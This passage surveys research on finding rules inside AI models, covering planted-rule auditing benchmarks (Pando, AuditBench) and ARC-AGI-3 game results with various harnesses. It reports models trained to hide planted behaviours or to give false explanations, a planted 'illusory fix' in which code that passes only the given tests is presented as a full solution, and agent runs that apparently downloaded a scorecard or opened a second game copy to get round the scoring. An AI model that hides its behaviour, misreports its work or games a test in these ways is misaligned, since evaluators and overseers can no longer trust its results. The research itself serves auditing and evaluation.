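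The last row comes from the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Only one team entered the part on variables. Its methods added non-linear steps to alignment search and did much better on facts about cities, but no better on the carry. Arad and colleagues caution that the higher scores need further checks, citing Sutter, Minder and colleagues' result on flexible maps. In the part on circuits, combining several methods helped, though no entry was best on every measure.

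### Searching for a planted rule

In all these tests, the researchers already had candidate rules or variables in mind. A harder test is to plant a rule in a model and ask an investigator who doesn't know the rule to find it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy received ten facts, such as a car's price and colour, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy the car. The planted rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of these facts. The researchers trained some copies to explain their answers truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give only the answer.

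The investigator, GPT-5.1, received a hidden model's answers to ten random inputs and the output of one tool. It wrote down a rule, which a second model applied to 90 more inputs. The table gives the share of the hidden model's answers that this rule predicted.

| Seen in addition to the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
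| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Intermediate activations read through the output layer | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the most useful tool was *relevance patching*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. Most other tools gave no reliable benefit. A simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, without access to the model's internals, scored 76.3% to 78.5%. Much of the best tool's benefit was therefore available to anyone who knew what kind of rule to look for.

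The tools helped more with finding the relevant facts than with predicting answers. With no explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. This score, called F1, falls when the investigator misses a relevant fact or names an irrelevant one. An investigator that named the right facts could still get a threshold wrong, for instance by setting the price limit too high.

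Zhong and colleagues also report something close to a false-alarm rate, which is how often an investigator named the misleading facts when the models gave false explanations. An investigator who relied on the explanations did so 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. With relevance patching, the rate was 5.7%, compared with 5.1% expected by chance, so the false explanations had no noticeable effect.

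An analysis of the scores suggests why the tools differed. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2% for activations read through the output layer. Those readings depended mostly on the fact itself. For example, they showed that the model had read about the price, but not whether it used the price.

### Hits without false alarms

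*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave the investigator less information. It planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to disclose them. Most of the behaviours are habits such as flattery, but one is a kind of illusory fix, in which the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that passes only the given tests and presenting it as a full solution.

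An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model without knowing what to look for. By chatting alone, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or altered activations improved results on some models and worsened them on others. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which three of four teams of human investigators found a hidden objective.

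These hit rates are generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. If at most one guess per run was right, fewer than 6% of guesses were right even with the best tool. Some of the wrong guesses may have described real quirks of the original Llama, which the researchers did not remove. And because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the hit rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Such false reports could be a problem, since one tool, which pushed the models' activations towards honesty, often made them claim faults they did not have. With that tool, the investigator's hit rate fell to 22.3%.

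An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool finds it. In the models that write code only for the given tests, sparse autoencoders found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the shortcut.

A model may not reliably show the behaviour planted in it, and if the behaviour is weak, a tool's failure to find it is only weak evidence against the tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, apparently smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. The hit rates above come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour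 more strongly than the original Llama.

### From planted rules to unplanned ones

Planted rules could be easier to find than rules that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while an unplanned behaviour may be spread more widely. In their trial, success depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

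Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative because the rules are simple and exact, so a tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument assumes that planting a rule always makes it easier to find, but a later study of the same models suggests that it doesn't always.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a rule can damage a model in ways that affect the tools. They planted 80 of the *Pando* rules again by training on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less harm to the models' general abilities. Reading activations through the output layer improved most as a way of finding the rule where those abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, the same tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).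 Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the tools' failures on *Pando*, but these correlations don't show that any particular tool would succeed on an undamaged model.

It is therefore hard to tell even whether to correct the results up or down. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. It seems especially risky to assume that the ranking of tools will hold for natural behaviours, since it changed with the method of planting.

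The bracket networks avoid part of this problem because nobody planted a particular rule in them. But the largest had only about 153,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues had to compare many networks whose rule they already knew to learn which heads predicted nesting. They acknowledge that this may not be possible for real models, and a tester with one large language model can't train 270 versions of it to find out which internal signs are reliable.

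## Interactive tasks in which rules must be found and carried forward

The designer of a game knows its rules, so a researcher can compare those rules with what a model does while looking for them. The designer of a grid puzzle also chooses the demonstrations, but in a game the model has to gather its own evidence. If it tries the wrong actions, several rules may still fit everything it has observed.

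### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, explains that the levels of a game share mechanics and that later levels add new objects, layouts or constraints.

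In the game LS20, for example, the player has to reach a goal that opens only if a key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists what each level requires. The first level needs one step on a tile that turns the key, the third adds a tile that changes the key's colour, and the fourth adds one that changes its shape.

They also give the scoring rule:

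score for a completed level = (human actions ÷ player's actions)², up to 1.15

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a player that completes only the first level, and does so at the human pace, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. If it takes twice as many actions as the human, it scores 1.2%.

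ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the human figure as the median among people who completed the level. A score of 100% is therefore well above an average person's score, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates at 48%.

A made-up game shows what a series of levels adds to a single answer. A token stands on a row of numbered cells, and pressing a key moves it to the right, usually by one cell. In level 1, one of the presses moves it two cells. At least three rules explain this:

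| The token moves two cells... | Level 1 (starts on 1, cell 3 is red) | Level 2 (starts on 2, cell 5 is red) |
|---|---|---|
| from a red cell | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| from cell 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| on the third press | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

If the goal in level 2 is cell 7, four presses reach it under any of these rules, so completing the level doesn't show which rule the player had in mind. But if the red-cell rule is the real one, a player that predicts every step using either of the other rules will find out by the third press that its rule is wrong, and a tester can see whether it changes its theory. The efficiency score also penalizes winning by trying everything.

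### A level won on the wrong theory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, reviews 160 replays and the reasoning the models gave. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The reviewers wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three types of failure but don't report how often each occurred.

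The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out how it helped. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By the sixth step, Opus had seen that one action turned the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined them into a plan. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks.

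The third type was completing a level without learning its rule. In the game ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. Level 1 was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter, but level 2 required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus then decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

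A tester who had seen only level 1 would have counted ka59 as a success. Level 2 was a separating input, and nobody had to think of the teleport theory beforehand, which is an advantage over the hand-made tests described earlier. But failing at level 2 doesn't show that a model had the wrong rule at level 1. In the game ar25, Opus correctly understood the mirrored movement in level 1. It also discovered level 2's new mechanic, a movable mirror axis, at step 227, but then adopted false rules about punching holes.

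The reviewers could tell these cases apart only by reading the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so they also ran it in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe its interpretations more explicitly. Its official score comes from the ordinary runs. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories and committed to none. That may be true, but asking GPT-5.5 for its interpretations could itself have made it produce more of them.

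### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The software around a model, or *harness*, sends it the grids, passes back its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward notes that it writes itself. The other, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations.

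Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
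| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Some of the early failures were probably failures of memory. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 grids would reach that limit. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A low score in the standard harness can therefore mean that a model found a rule but didn't retain it.

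The preserved reasoning may not account for most of the difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little to preserve, and most of the difference must have come from how it handled the conversation.

Difficulty reading the grids may also have kept models from showing some of their ability to find rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games with hidden rules, describes imitations of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although no leading model scored as much as 1% on ARC-AGI-3 itself in March. The imitations did not exactly reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles, so they may have been easier in other ways too.

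### What a tester can check when the memory is unreadable

With the adapter, a tester still sees every grid and every action. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This leaves little room for trial and error, so it's strong evidence that the model had rules good enough for those levels, but it doesn't show what the rules were. A theory like Opus's in ka59 might work for a few levels, and the tester would learn of it only when it failed on a later one. To learn more without reading the model's memory, a designer could add levels on which the wrong theories a model is likely to form would fail.

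The notes in the standard harness are more informative, though sometimes hard to read. In the game s5i5, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Old grids eventually drop out of the conversation, so a rule from level 1 may remain only in these notes. A tester could change a note and see whether the model acts on the false version, much like inserting a mistake into a reasoning trace. People outside the provider can't run this test on a state they can't read or edit.

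The best-scoring set-up currently provides the least direct evidence of which rule the model used. This may change, because Claude Fable 5.2 has now reached 81.2% with notes.

### The model and the software around it

A harness can also do much more than provide memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that requires the model to attach a prediction to every batch of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. The model can find the rules with this harness, but it would be odd to give the model all the credit.

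The Decoder reported at the launch that the foundation kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the harness developers. This is a good reason to exclude software written for a particular game, but it applies less well to general software that contains no game rules. A rule such as "the key must match the goal" would be a developer's if they had written it into the harness. But when the model writes the rule and the harness only stores it, the model has found the rule itself, though it may depend on the harness to keep it.

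*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses files to store confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and reusable scripts. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. Unlike test-time training, playing a game doesn't change the model's weights, so afterward the rule exists only in the files, and a new copy of the model without them would have to start again. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness called Arcgentica, in which the model in charge doesn't play the game itself and receives only summaries from other agents, so the complete rule may not exist in any single part of the system.

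It seems best to credit the whole system with finding the rule, then vary one part at a time to learn what each contributes.

### Rules written as programs

Some systems write their theory of the game as a program, which makes it readable and exact. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the agent receives empty Python templates and fills them in as it plays. The program reconstructs the state of the game from the grid, predicts what each action will do, and draws the predicted grid.

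A verifier then replays all the recorded actions through the program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, express a similar check as a set of mismatches:

mismatches = all steps where the program's prediction differs from the recorded outcome

The program passes if the set is empty. The agent can then search for a winning plan inside the program without using any actions in the real game. Rodionov's plan executor carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a real grid differs from the predicted one.

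When the actions come from such a search, the written rule almost certainly affected them. This is much better evidence than a rule a model states alongside its answer. However, Rodionov's agent could also act without the executor, so a tester would have to check which actions came from a plan.

The agent played each of the 25 public games once. It completed 15 with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29%. Rodionov developed most of the system on a single game, LS20, and warns that only hidden games can show how well it generalises.

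The same study shows another way to win without inferring a rule. In an earlier version of the set-up, one GPT-5.5 run appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game dc22. A GPT-5.4 run seems to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Either would make a model look unusually quick at finding rules. Rodionov discarded the old results, blocked both methods and removed the names of the games before the runs reported above.

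### Programs that memorise exceptions

Passing the replay check shows only that a program reproduces the recorded moves. In the made-up game, a program with the line "move two cells from cell 3" reproduces level 1 perfectly. So does a program that stores the four recorded moves and looks them up. When level 2 contradicts the first program, the agent can add an exception by changing the line to "move two cells from cell 3 in level 1, and from cell 5 in level 2". The program then passes again, but it will fail on level 3. Each repair of this kind is an illusory fix, because the agent still hasn't found the rule about red cells.

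Rodionov tried to prevent this by repeatedly prompting the agent to replace special cases with shared rules. A follow-up from July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested what each part of the system added by comparing four versions. The first kept its theory as text, the second had to write a program, the third also received the prompts to simplify, and the fourth added exact replay with fixed templates. All four could run Python. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each played at two levels of reasoning effort.

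The version with replay checks came first in all four combinations of model and effort, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. The prompts to simplify helped in three of the four. Requiring a program did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the plain program version at both levels of effort. Using a stronger model often made more difference than any of these changes. The replay version also had templates and prompts to simplify, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Rodionov adds that exact matching may lead an agent to fit incidental visual details.

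Zeng and colleagues found a clearer benefit from programs. On the ten public games that took people the most actions, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full Schema system and 58.8% when it had to keep its theory in prose. Removing the replay check lowered the score to 62.3%. In one game without that check, the agent changed its program to fit the current level, and the share of its history that the program reproduced fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Replay is good at catching a repair that breaks something the program used to reproduce, but it can't catch a repair that handles every known case separately.

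A program can also be right about the game and still lead to poor play. When a version of Schema without its planning tools reached level 5 of LS20, its program passed all 252 checks. This version then took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full system, because it worked out its routes by hand. From the score alone, this would be hard to distinguish from a failure to find the rule.

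Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, found something similar across 25 games. When software automatically triggered a repair after each failed check, the programs reproduced the record much more accurately than when Opus 4.8 decided for itself when to ask for help, but the score was lower (83.07 against 88.49). They note that a program may predict every move correctly without showing what the goal is. Each method was run only once, so the five-point difference could be partly chance.

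The newest models hardly need such help to do well on the public games. In *Tycho*'s updated tests with GPT-6.2 and recent Claude models, every method averaged at least 98.68, including the one where the agent reasons directly, without a program. These models came out after the games, so they may have seen material about the games in training. Lehmann and colleagues report that the Claude models don't write a program unless someone asks, so a tester who wants a readable rule has to ask for one, even if the model could win without it.

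### Stating a rule and skipping the test

Aioanei and colleagues studied whether a model tests the rules it states. They used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and their competition entry's best score was 34.38, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

In one play of LS20, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key so that it matched the goal. The model noticed a flash but concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened, as both the wrong explanation and the right one predicted. Stepping on the plus again would have shown which explanation was right. The model corrected itself several replies later, after it had already relied on the wrong explanation.

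People turned the key a second time before entering the goal in 9 of 18 plays, while this version of the model did so in one of four. Nobody knows whether these people were testing a theory. Repeated turning isn't a reliable sign of a test, since an earlier version of the model turned the key five times in one play and nine in another after mistaking the match for the end of the level.

The researchers then gave AI agents the games' source code and had them read 50 plays in which the model got stuck. An action or a look at the record counted as a test only if the model did it because of a prediction and then compared the result with that prediction. The model stated a rule in all 50 plays. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11, tested it partly in 25, and did not test it in 14. In one play of the game cd82, the model completed a level and took this as proof that its whole table of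 how paint pours was correct, although the winning plan had never used a pour to the left.

These counts are unreliable. A second, blind reading of 32 of the plays found a test in 21 of them, compared with 8 in the first reading, and the kappa for agreement between the two readings was 0.31. The sample contains only plays that got stuck, so it can't show that successful plays involve more testing. A count based on the model's code is more objective. Of 9,170 programs in 100 plays, 145 defined a function to predict the next state, and six of those compared the function's predictions with the record. This count would miss any checks the model made in other ways.

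Training a model to test its rules more often led it to complete fewer game levels. Aioanei and colleagues trained the model on 736 of its own replies, rewritten to include checks. The share of rule-defining replies that checked the rule against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels completed on 30 games kept out of the training fell from 141 to 55. The median reply became more than three times as long while the time limit per game stayed the same, so the time spent checking may explain much of the drop. The model also had no chance to learn when a check was worthwhile, because every training example contained one.

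Schema's results suggest that quick, automatic checks help where long, written ones did not, though the models and games were different. Its software compares each prediction with the outcome and calls the model only when they differ. Removing this step lowered Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 52.4%.

A single failed play is also weak evidence of what a model can't do. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays to an earlier point, with the board and conversation intact, and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level without any help in 19 of the 40 continuations, so a useless fix tested once would have appeared to work about half the time. Similarly, Opus might have abandoned the teleport theory in another run of ka59.

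This method let the researchers test whether telling the model what it had missed would help. In the game VC33, the model had missed a bar briefly turning orange between two of the images it saw. A note pointing this out raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. At three points in other games, completions were 14 of 30 with or without similar notes. The model nearly always mentioned the colour there, but evidently didn't use it.

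### Activations during play

There seems to be no published study of a model's activations while it plays ARC-AGI-3. The closest work is on board games. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of threats, illegal positions and winners inside language models trained on a board game by reinforcement learning. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses models whose activations encode the board position. When researchers changed the encoded position, the models' predicted moves changed to match, which is strong evidence that the models use this information. But these models had learned their games during training, so the results don't show how a model represents a rule it has just worked out.

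Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the highest-scoring models, but they could inspect those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A researcher could restore a play to the moment after the key turns, then collect continuations in which the model treats the plus as collected and others in which it treats the plus as what turns the key. Swapping activations between the two groups should change whether the model predicts that the plus will be there when it returns. The comparison would need many continuations without a swap, because the model sometimes corrects itself anyway.
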